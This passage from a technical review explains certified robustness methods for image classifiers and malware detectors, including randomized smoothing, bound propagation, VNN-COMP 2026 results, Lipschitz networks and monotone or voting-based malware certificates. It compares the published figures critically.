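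Their main comparison is with Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise. On CIFAR-10, Dual Randomized Smoothing raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 39.2% to 45.3%, and at radius 1.0 from 21.3% to 24.7%. The ImageNet results, in per cent, also include two fixed noise levels:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
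| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The ImageNet gains that Sun and colleagues report, such as 17.1% at radius 1.0, are relative improvements over Multiscale. The fixed noise level of 0.5 did better than their method at every radius up to 1.5, even though they had fine-tuned their classifier and the fixed-noise version was off the shelf. At radius 2.0, the fixed level of 1.0 did better. Varying the noise helps a system that must give certificates over a wide range of radii. On these figures, a company that needs certificates at only one known radius would do at least as well with the right fixed σ, and would avoid the extra training and computation.

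### The best ImageNet results and what they cost

Smoothing works well only if f classifies noisy pictures correctly, and a classifier trained on clean ones usually does not. Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training pictures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead put a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The proof still holds because it treats the two models together as f. Without retraining, they reached a certified accuracy of 71% at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

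The denoiser's mistakes can make the cleaned picture differ enough from the original to confuse the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, address this by adjusting the noise on each training picture so that the denoised version is especially hard to classify, then training the classifier on the result. This produced the highest certified accuracy among the recent results, with 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5.

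However, they tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Carlini and colleagues' method, with a fine-tuned classifier, scored 59% at the same radius in the same comparison, so some of the lead could be due to chance.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) focused on reducing computation. They trained one network to produce similar internal descriptions of the same picture at different noise levels, and then taught it the labels. The network needs no separate denoiser, so each noisy copy takes only one pass through it.

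| Method | Noisy copies | Pictures tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 110 seconds |
| Lei and colleagues, smaller model | 10,000 | 500 | 62.6% | 45.2% | 6 seconds |
| Lei and colleagues, larger model | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 101 seconds |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | About 4 minutes (estimate) |

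The times are only a rough guide because the processors differed. The last one is an estimate based on Carlini and colleagues' method, which certifies pictures in the same way. Lei and colleagues timed that method at 3 minutes 52 seconds per picture. Another method with a diffusion model took 52 minutes.

Accuracy figures are also hard to compare between papers, because a better base classifier can matter as much as a better smoothing method. When Lei and colleagues tested Carlini and colleagues' method with a classifier that matched their own model in size, they measured 61% accuracy at radius 0.5, ten points below the original result.

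These running times help explain the small test sets. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, and certifying them all on one processor would take 134 days at 3 minutes 52 seconds each, or three and a half days at 6 seconds each.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of this work. They run the network once on the clean input and use its local slope to approximate how noise would spread the output scores. They then draw random samples from that approximate distribution, which takes much less computation than running the network again. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, their method was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

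Lin and colleagues argue that the method preserves the formal guarantee, but their confidence bound applies to the probability of A under the approximation, and the theorem requires a bound on the actual probability. The approximation also assumes that the network is nearly linear around the input, which suits small noise, but smoothing normally uses large noise. An auditor should ask for a proven limit on the approximation error before accepting such a radius as a certificate.

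### Why smoothing is weak against small changes everywhere

All of these radii use the ℓ2 norm. If an input has d values, a change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can have an ℓ2 norm as large as ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every such change only if ε is less than R/√d. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the same conversion.

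A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. Dividing the worked example's ℓ2 radius of 1.91 by 388 gives an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.0049, little more than one brightness level out of 255. The common research budget of 0.031 would need an ℓ2 radius of 12. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, σ would have to be more than 3, three times the full brightness range, and no classifier could recognise much in a picture with that much noise.

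CIFAR-10 pictures have only 3,072 values, so the same budget needs a radius of about 1.7. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned system certified 8.8% of pictures at radius 1.75, far below the 47% accuracy that adversarial training kept under Athalye and colleagues' attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget, although the 47% figure comes with no proof.

Changing the type of noise does not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers a broad class of noise in which each input value gets an independent random number from the same distribution. It proves that for any ℓp norm with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), up to a constant factor. For ℓ∞ (p = ∞), that is 1/√d, the same rate as Gaussian noise. Two kinds of uniform noise are worse, with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/d, so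 making d four times as large cuts their limit to a quarter rather than a half.

Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution pictures tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224 × 224 picture to 56 × 56 averages each block of 16 pixels into one, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4. The larger picture can therefore tolerate four times as much noise, and its ℓ2 radius can be four times as large. Since √d is also four times as large, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This works only when the extra values repeat much of the same information, as neighbouring pixels do.

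A related limit applies to the ℓ2 norm itself. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), whose method differs from Sun and colleagues' despite the name, cites a proof that the certified ℓ2 radius is at most about 5/√d times the typical length of the noise. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ regardless of the input dimension d. Larger inputs therefore reduce the ℓ2 radius only if they force the designer to use a smaller σ.

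The proofs by Kumar and colleagues cover only smoothing that uses the class probabilities under one kind of noise, so a method that used more information about f might do better. The 2023 survey mentions two attempts to get around the limits, by reducing the number of input dimensions and by sampling from a second noise distribution, but it found little other work. For now, a company that expects small changes to every value of a large input cannot count on Gaussian smoothing for a useful certificate.

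## Certifying a prediction by bounding the network's outputs

Random noise gives weak certificates when an attacker can make a small change to every value of an input. Bounding methods handle such changes directly by calculating limits that a network's outputs stay within for every input in a region, such as all pictures whose brightness values each differ from the original by at most 2 out of 255. If these limits show that the same class has the highest score throughout the region, no change within it can alter the prediction. The calculation uses the network's parameters instead of random samples, so the proof is certain apart from rounding errors.

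### Intervals on a small network

A neural network calculates its answer in layers. Each unit, or neuron, adds up the previous layer's values with certain weights and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
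- margin = h1 − h2 + 0.3

A positive margin means class A and a negative one means class B. For the input (1, 0), both neurons output 1 and the margin is 0.3, so the answer is A. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Interval bound propagation carries the range of possible values through the network one layer at a time:

1. x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.
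2. x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. ReLU leaves these ranges unchanged because they are positive.
3. The margin is at least 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1.

The lower limit is negative, so the method cannot certify the prediction. But the intervals combine two cases that cannot occur together, since h1 can be 0.8 only if x1 is 0.9, and h2 can be 1.2 only if x1 is 1.1.

Keeping the formulas instead of the ranges avoids this mistake. Both sums stay positive, so the margin is (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) + 0.3, which simplifies to 0.3 − 2x2. Since x2 is at most 0.1, the margin is at least +0.1, and no attack within the budget can change the answer. Intervals take very little compute, but they don't record which inputs several neurons share, and the resulting error tends to grow with each layer.

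### Linear relaxation, then branch and bound

That simplification worked because ReLU received only positive numbers. If a sum can be positive or negative, its range includes ReLU's bend, so no single straight line describes ReLU over that range. Linear relaxation encloses ReLU between two straight lines and carries both through the network.

For example, take the same network at the input (0.14, 0) with a budget of 0.14. Both sums now lie between −0.14 and 0.42. Over that range, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.75z + 0.105, and never below any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. A large h2 lowers the margin, so the method replaces h2 with its upper line and h1 with its lower line. With α = 0.75, this gives

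margin ≥ 0.75(x1 − x2) − 0.75(x1 + x2) − 0.105 + 0.3 = 0.195 − 1.5x2 ≥ −0.015.

This is much closer to a proof than the −0.12 from plain intervals, but it still fails. The slope also matters, because α = 0 gives −0.12 again. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called α,β-CROWN that searches for good slopes automatically on a graphics processor.

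Branch and bound deals with the cases that remain by splitting them. Here it splits on the sign of x1 + x2:

- If x1 + x2 is positive or zero, h2 is exactly x1 + x2. Since h1 is at least x1 − x2, the margin is at least 0.3 − 2x2, which is at least 0.02.
- If x1 + x2 is negative, h2 is 0, and the margin is at least 0.3.

Both limits are positive, so the prediction is certified. In a larger network, the tool keeps splitting until it has proved every branch, found an input that breaks the property, or run out of time. With unlimited time it would always reach an answer, because once every ReLU is on a known side of its bend, the network is a linear formula.

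### Why exact verification can take so long

Each ReLU with an uncertain sign can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Good bounds usually rule out most of these at once, but no known method does so for every network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) cite a proof in *Lipschitz Thinking* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification is therefore as hard as many logic and scheduling problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast.

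One of the competition's test sets consists of logic puzzles converted into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every condition of the puzzle, and a second output rejects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce an accepted answer exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

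But the worst case is a poor guide to any particular network. Four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verification tools. In July 2026 its organisers reported results for 13 tools they had run on cloud computers of equal cost. Each question had a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

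α,β-CROWN came first. Its team, led from the University of Illinois, had already won four years running by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

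| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 | About 100 seconds | 150 of 150 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
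| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The verification questions also differed. In some of those for VGG16, the attacker could change only one pixel.

The 94% also doesn't estimate how often verification succeeds in ordinary use, because the people who proposed the questions chose which ones to include. They removed CIFAR-100 pictures that basic linear relaxation could certify. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then linear relaxation without branching, certified none of the remaining pictures, while α,β-CROWN certified 127. On the malware classifiers, SuperSimple settled 149 of the 150 questions, so branching made little difference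 there.

A perfect score can also be misleading. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than the overall winner. The proposers had removed most images with known attacks from that set, so a faulty tool that always reported a proof could have earned the same score.

### Aircraft avoidance: few inputs and written rules

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its original version looks up its advice in 2 gigabytes of tables. The neural-network version needs only 3 megabytes, according to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021).

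Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists their five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The networks select one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Engineers wrote ten rules for these networks. Under one of them, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, for any combination of distance, angle and speed within stated ranges. A proof of this rule therefore covers every encounter in those ranges, including ones nobody has recorded, and engineers can complete it before the aircraft flies. A robustness certificate for a picture classifier covers only inputs close to one picture, so each new picture needs its own proof.

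Having only five inputs also makes the search easier. A tool can divide each input's range into ten parts and check the resulting 100,000 boxes separately. With 3,072 inputs, even dividing each range in two would produce more boxes than any computer could check.

*Reluplex* (2017) demonstrated an early exact verifier on these networks. Some of its proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions in at most 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. The tools proved that the network obeys the rule in 139 cases. In the other 47 they found a counterexample, which is a specific encounter where the network breaks the rule and which engineers can then work to fix.

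Fast approximate bounds are not always enough. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023), an exact method proved one rule for one network in about half an hour, while an approximate method stopped without a proof after about half a minute. On another network, the approximate method succeeded in 13 seconds and the exact one took nearly four minutes. It therefore makes sense to try the approximate method first.

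This approach works only if engineers can write the rules as simple formulas about inputs and outputs. A proof also covers only the network, so a faulty sensor could still feed it the wrong distance.

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Ordinary training produces networks whose bounds are usually too loose to prove much. At each step, certified training calculates the worst scores that the bounds allow for a training picture and adjusts the network to improve them. This calculation overstates the danger, but a good result comes with a proof. Adversarial training instead uses the worst input that an attack can find, which may understate the danger.

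In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report that the best methods use interval bounds, even though these are loose. Training pushes the network towards weights for which these bounds work well.

The small network shows why this can reduce clean accuracy. At (1, 0) with a budget of 0.1, intervals gave the margin a lower limit of −0.1. Training could raise this limit to +0.1 by halving the weights on h1 and h2, so that the margin becomes 0.5h1 − 0.5h2 + 0.3. But this also halves the network's response to x2. The original network gives (1, 0.2) a margin of −0.1 and labels it B, while the new one gives it +0.1 and labels it A. If B was correct, the change that made (1, 0) certifiable has caused an error at (1, 0.2).

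Designers can soften this effect by combining losses, the penalties for error that training tries to reduce. One method, MTL-IBP, uses

α × (loss from the bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss from an attack),

where α is now a weight between 0 and 1. A larger α favours proofs. Another method, SABR, calculates intervals over only a small box around an input that an attack has found. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several methods over the whole range of trade-offs. SABR generally did better when clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP when certificates did. They also found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, because those papers had often tuned the competing methods poorly.

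Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained with MTL-IBP. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures. The seven-layer design and the ℓ∞ budgets are standard in this research, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses them. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories.

| Pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
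|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven layers | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven layers | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider version | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The wider CIFAR-10 network may not be less robust than the narrower one at 2/255. If every image whose check timed out were safe, the wider network's figure would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower one. Across six networks, 2,994 checks timed out, using almost 35 days of computing in total.

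At the common research budget of 8/255 (0.031), a certified accuracy of 35.5% is well below what attack-tested networks reach. Brau and colleagues put the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a network that was trained on 300 million generated images and has no proof of robustness. Better certified networks may exist, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the undisputed leaders at this budget.

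### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving its input by a distance d can never change its output by more than L × d. The small network's margin has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the ℓ2 norm. At (1, 0) the margin is 0.3, so an attacker must move the input by at least 0.3/2 = 0.15 to bring the margin to zero. This distance is the certified radius, and calculating it takes one run of the network and one division.

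With many classes, each with its own score, the ℓ2 radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

A useful L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers always gives a valid L, but it is usually far too large. If each of 20 layers could double a distance, the product would exceed a million, even though the network may never stretch a real change to the input by that much. Lipschitz networks are designed to avoid this problem. Most of their layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it, so each of these layers has a constant of 1. The whole network also has a constant of 1.

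Training must then produce large gaps between the scores, because a network that barely distinguishes the classes can certify only tiny radii. A large gap guarantees little without a known L, though. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture on which an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of 0.07. A Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 on the same picture.

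Standard attention layers, the central component of the transformers behind today's language models, have no Lipschitz constant. They multiply parts of the input by each other, so the effect of a small change can grow without limit as the input values increase. Researchers have built substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks.

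In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest Lipschitz networks so far by updating the orthogonal matrices directly during training and replacing a compute-intensive image operation with simple shifts.

| Pictures | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
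| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

The smallest radius lets an attacker change a single brightness value by only 36 out of 255. The CIFAR-10 network also trained on generated pictures, which raised a smaller version's certified accuracy at that radius from 73.2% to 79.2%. On ImageNet, one pass through the training pictures took about 18 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors. Increasing the network from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters added only 1.3 percentage points at radius 1.0, so size alone is unlikely to close the gap with smoothing soon.

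### Choosing between bounds and random noise

| Method | Which networks | Guarantee | Time to certify one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds with branch and bound | Those the tool supports, preferably with certified training | Certain, apart from rounding errors | From about a second to no answer after 1,000 seconds |
| Lipschitz network | Specially designed and trained | Certain, apart from rounding errors | One run of the network |
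| Random noise | Any classifier that works on noisy inputs | Holds with a stated probability | Thousands of runs; 6 seconds to 4 minutes in the ImageNet tests |

Bounds are the better choice for small changes to every pixel value. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they certified 35.5% of images, while Sun and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 8.8% at roughly the ℓ2 radius needed to cover the same budget. Smoothing with random noise works much better for larger ℓ2 changes to large images. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, Lei and colleagues certified 51.2% of images with smoothing, more than twice the figure for the 2-billion-parameter Lipschitz network. A Lipschitz network makes sense when every prediction needs an immediate certificate and a small radius is enough.

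Frequent retraining also affects the choice. A branch-and-bound proof applies to only one set of weights, so a company that retrains every week would have to redo its proofs every week. A Lipschitz network's limit is built into its design, so it still holds after retraining, although the margins, and therefore the radii, can shrink.

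## Certifying detectors of malicious files

Limiting the size of a change does not suit program files, because malware writers can edit as many bytes as they like, provided the program still runs and does its harm. In *RS-Del* (2023), Huang, Marchant and colleagues counted the byte edits made by five published attacks on Windows malware detectors. The median ranged from 17, for an attack on header fields that don't affect how the program runs, to 2.1 million, for one that appends pieces of harmless programs.

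A second difficulty is that attackers edit files, while most detectors read lists of features. Copying a function from a harmless program adds several features at once, and some feature lists correspond to no working program. A certificate for malware detection therefore has to state which edits to the file it covers. Existing designs cover additions of any size, edits to one continuous block, or a fixed number of byte edits.

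### A score that additions cannot lower

A monotone detector's score never falls when a feature is added or increases. In this invented example, two detectors each add up the weights of the features in a file and flag the file if the total is 4 or more.

| Feature | Ordinary weight | Monotone weight |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts files | +3 | +3 |
| Deletes backups | +2 | +2 |
| Has a trusted digital signature | −3 | 0 |

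Ransomware with the first two features scores 5 on both detectors. If its writers fraudulently obtain a signature, the ordinary detector's score drops to 2 and the file passes, but the monotone detector's score stays at 5. The monotone detector has no negative weights, so adding any number of features cannot lower its score, even if the attacker knows every weight. Microsoft has used monotone models in its antivirus product since late 2018, and gives LockerGoga, a ransomware strain with a trusted signature, as an example of what they can catch.

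The guarantee fails if the attacker can remove or hide a feature. Suppose the ransomware encrypts its backup-deleting command and decrypts it only while running. A detector that reads the file without running it no longer finds that feature, so the score falls to 3 and the malware passes, although its behavior hasn't changed. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a whole program until launch, can hide most of its features at once.

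Monotone detectors also discard useful evidence. A signed backup program that encrypts files and deletes old backups scores 2 on the ordinary detector but 5 on the monotone one, which wrongly flags it. Raising the threshold to 6 would prevent this false alarm, but the detector would then miss the ransomware.

### When an addition lowers a feature

Monotone weights are not enough if adding material to a file can lower a feature. EMBER's features include each byte value's share of the file. If a value fills 500 of 1,000 bytes, appending 9,000 bytes with other values cuts its share from 50% to 5%.

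Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a detector resists a set of edits if those edits never lower any feature and the detector is monotone, meaning its score never falls when features rise. They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one that uses different features. The simplest such feature is the robust detector's own verdict, 0 for benign and 1 for malicious, which no permitted edit can turn from 1 to 0.

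To meet the first condition, they chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows files and tested on 55,000 malicious files from other malware families and 4,611 benign ones. They then ran eight attacks, for up to 60 seconds each, on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.

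| Detector | AUC, 40 features | Files that resisted all attacks | AUC, EMBER | Files that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone decision trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With EMBER's features, the monotone detectors resisted slightly fewer attacks than the ordinary ones. With the 40 features, the ordinary network also resisted every attack, but only the monotone detectors have a proof of robustness. The proof does not cover attackers who have the source code and can remove imported functions.

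The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but the AUC limits how much malware the monotone trees could catch at any given rate. A detector that catches a share t of malware at a false-alarm rate f catches at least that share at every higher false-alarm rate, so its AUC is at least t(1 − f). With an AUC of 0.762, the monotone trees could catch at most 0.762/0.995, or 77%, of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and they might catch far less.

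Gimenez and colleagues also built ERDALT, which learns combinations of features whose values attacks do not lower. If attackers replace one Windows function with an equivalent, the count of the first falls, but the combined count stays the same. ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER's features and resisted attacks on 96% of files. Its proof requires the training data to include every change an attack can make to the features. The researchers trained it on 1,033 attack files, which are not guaranteed to include every such change, so its robustness is only empirical.

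### The cost on newer files

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested monotone detectors under more realistic conditions. Using a set of 224,965 Android apps, they trained detectors on the apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps. An attacker with full knowledge of the model evaded all but one of the ordinary detectors at least 95% of the time, and the other 64% of the time. No attack evaded a monotone detector. The researchers calculated each fragment's effect on the features from earlier measurements, without rebuilding every app.

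Making a detector monotone cut its F1 score by 23% for a linear model, 37% for decision trees and 65% for a neural network. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Constraining only the network's last layer didn't stop the attack, which succeeded every time because added features could still cancel malicious evidence in earlier layers.

Their own detector, MalSets, lost 20%. It converts each feature's name into a list of numbers, so it can use names that first appear after training. For each position in the list, it keeps only the largest value across all features. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights.

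MalSets had an F1 of 38.4%, against 48.1% for the version without the constraint. At that score, MalSets made roughly 3.2 mistakes, either false alarms or missed malware, for every malicious app it caught. The unconstrained version made about 2.2, so the task was hard even without the guarantee.

A monotone detector also cannot separate malware from a benign app that has all the same features and more, because the benign app must score at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found that this affects 32% of the malware when detectors use only 10,000 selected features, but 3% when they use every feature.

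### Voting over separate parts of a file

Window voting works on a file's raw bytes. It cuts the file into windows of equal size, classifies each one separately and takes the majority verdict, so an edit can change only the votes of the windows it touches. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, count a tie as malicious. A continuous edit of p bytes touches at most

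Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

windows of z bytes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Overwriting a window can take a vote from the malicious side and give it to the benign side, so the malicious verdict is certain to survive if

malicious votes ≥ benign votes + 2Δ.

Suppose a file has 100 windows of 512 bytes, and 70 of them vote malicious, a lead of 40 votes. Then Δ can be at most 20, and no contiguous overwrite of up to 19 × 512 = 9,728 bytes can change the verdict. Scattered edits could change it with far fewer bytes, because changing one byte in each of 21 malicious windows could flip 21 votes.

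Inserted material adds votes without replacing any, so the required lead is only Δ. The method first pads each section of the program to a whole number of windows, so that an insertion doesn't shift everything after it. In the example, an attacker could insert 19,968 bytes between sections without changing the verdict.

The published insertion condition requires a margin one vote too small if new bytes can also fall into a partly filled window. Suppose 10 windows vote 6 to 4 for malicious, and the last window, which votes malicious, is partly empty. Inserting a block one window long gives Δ = 2, which satisfies the condition. But the block could flip the last window's vote and add a new window that votes benign, so the file would be classified as benign by 6 votes to 5.

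Gibert and colleagues used 77,102 Windows files of up to 1 megabyte, with the newest reserved for testing. One of their networks, with 1,024-byte windows, had 96.5% clean accuracy and the following certified accuracy:

| Size of edit, as a share of the file | Overwriting | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 89.2% | 94.5% |
| 40% | 65.8% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 0% | 87.5% |
| 100% | Not tested | 0% |

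These are large edits, and the proof involves no random sampling. But attackers can easily double a file's size, and the certificate then covers nothing. It also doesn't cover recompiling or packing a program, which can alter every window. Even one extra instruction near the start of a code section can shift all the later code in that section.

The researchers also tested an attack on 500 malicious files, combining several kinds of insertion. Window voting still caught 79% to 85% of them, depending on the network. Two of the three ordinary networks caught about a third, but the other caught 81%, so window voting improved on that design by only two percentage points.

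### Deleting bytes at random

Huang and colleagues certify against a stated edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. These edits can be anywhere in the file. Their method makes many copies of the file, randomly deletes most of the bytes in each, and takes a vote over the copies.

If each byte has a probability q of deletion, a copy loses all r edited bytes with probability qʳ. Such a copy contains no trace of the edits, so they can affect at most a share 1 − qʳ of the votes. If a share μ of the original copies vote malicious, the altered file keeps its majority as long as

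μ − (1 − qʳ) > 1/2.

With q = 99.5% and r = 100, about 61% of copies lose all the edited bytes, so the edits can change at most 39% of the votes. If 95% of the votes were originally for malicious, at least 55% still are. This file is certified against up to 119 edits, and the limit would be only 138 even if the original vote were unanimous.

On a test set of 13,904 Windows files, the median certified distance was 137 bytes, or 0.06% of the file. Each certificate holds with 95% probability. The detector missed 6.8% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while the same network without random deletion missed 1.8%.

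The company can shift protection towards malicious files, since attackers rarely want a harmless file flagged. Huang and colleagues labelled a file malicious if the underlying classifier flagged just 5% of its copies, and made that classifier stricter about flagging copies to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median certified distance rose to 578 bytes for malware and fell to 10 bytes for benign files.

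That guarantee still covers only two of the five attacks tested, both of which edit file headers. The other three changed at least 17,000 bytes by moving code, filling unused space or appending harmless content. Tests against those three gave mixed results. With 97% deletion, the success rate of the attack that appends harmless content fell from 99% to 54% on one dataset but rose from 76% to 100% on another.

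The second dataset came from two weeks of submissions to VirusTotal, a commercial threat-intelligence service, so it is closer to what a security company receives. Clean accuracy on this dataset fell from 98.9% to 92.1% with 97% deletion and to 86.9% with 99%. Computing time is another obstacle. Certifying the first test set at 95% deletion took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, while ordinary predictions for the whole set took five minutes.

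### A certificate that does not follow from its proof

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) randomly changes EMBER's features instead of the file's bytes. The method divides the 2,381 features into groups of about 50, sets some groups to zero, and adds Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. It takes a vote over 50 such copies and then calculates an ℓ2 radius with the Gaussian smoothing formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

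That formula assumes noise on every feature. Here, most copies leave any given feature either untouched or at zero, so a tiny change can flip most of the votes. Suppose a classifier labels a file malicious if one feature is below 0.5, and that feature is 0.49 in a particular file. If a fifth of the groups become zero and σ is 0.3, about 96% of copies vote malicious, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. Raising the feature by 0.02, which is within that radius, makes about 76% of copies vote benign, so the published radius is not a certificate.

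Even a valid radius in feature space would guarantee little about changes to actual files. If the detector records file size in bytes without rescaling, adding one byte changes that feature by 1, which is several times the radius in the example.

The empirical results look much better. The data included 26,452 malicious files, along with benign files from Windows, GitHub and a public dataset. When tested on a random fifth of the data, the detector caught 99.87% of the malware. Its accuracy and precision imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.25%. Because the split was random, the test doesn't show whether the detector performs worse on newer malware.

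The attack tests were also weak. Giri and colleagues rewrote malicious files with PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's instructions but not its behaviour. The undefended detector still caught 99.80% of them, against 99.86% for the defended one. The detectors differed clearly only when the researchers also disturbed the features directly. With 40% of the feature groups disturbed, the undefended detector caught 84.1% and the defended one 99.6%, but the defended one had trained on similar disturbances. They did not show that a working program could have those features.

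### Running at an acceptable false-alarm rate

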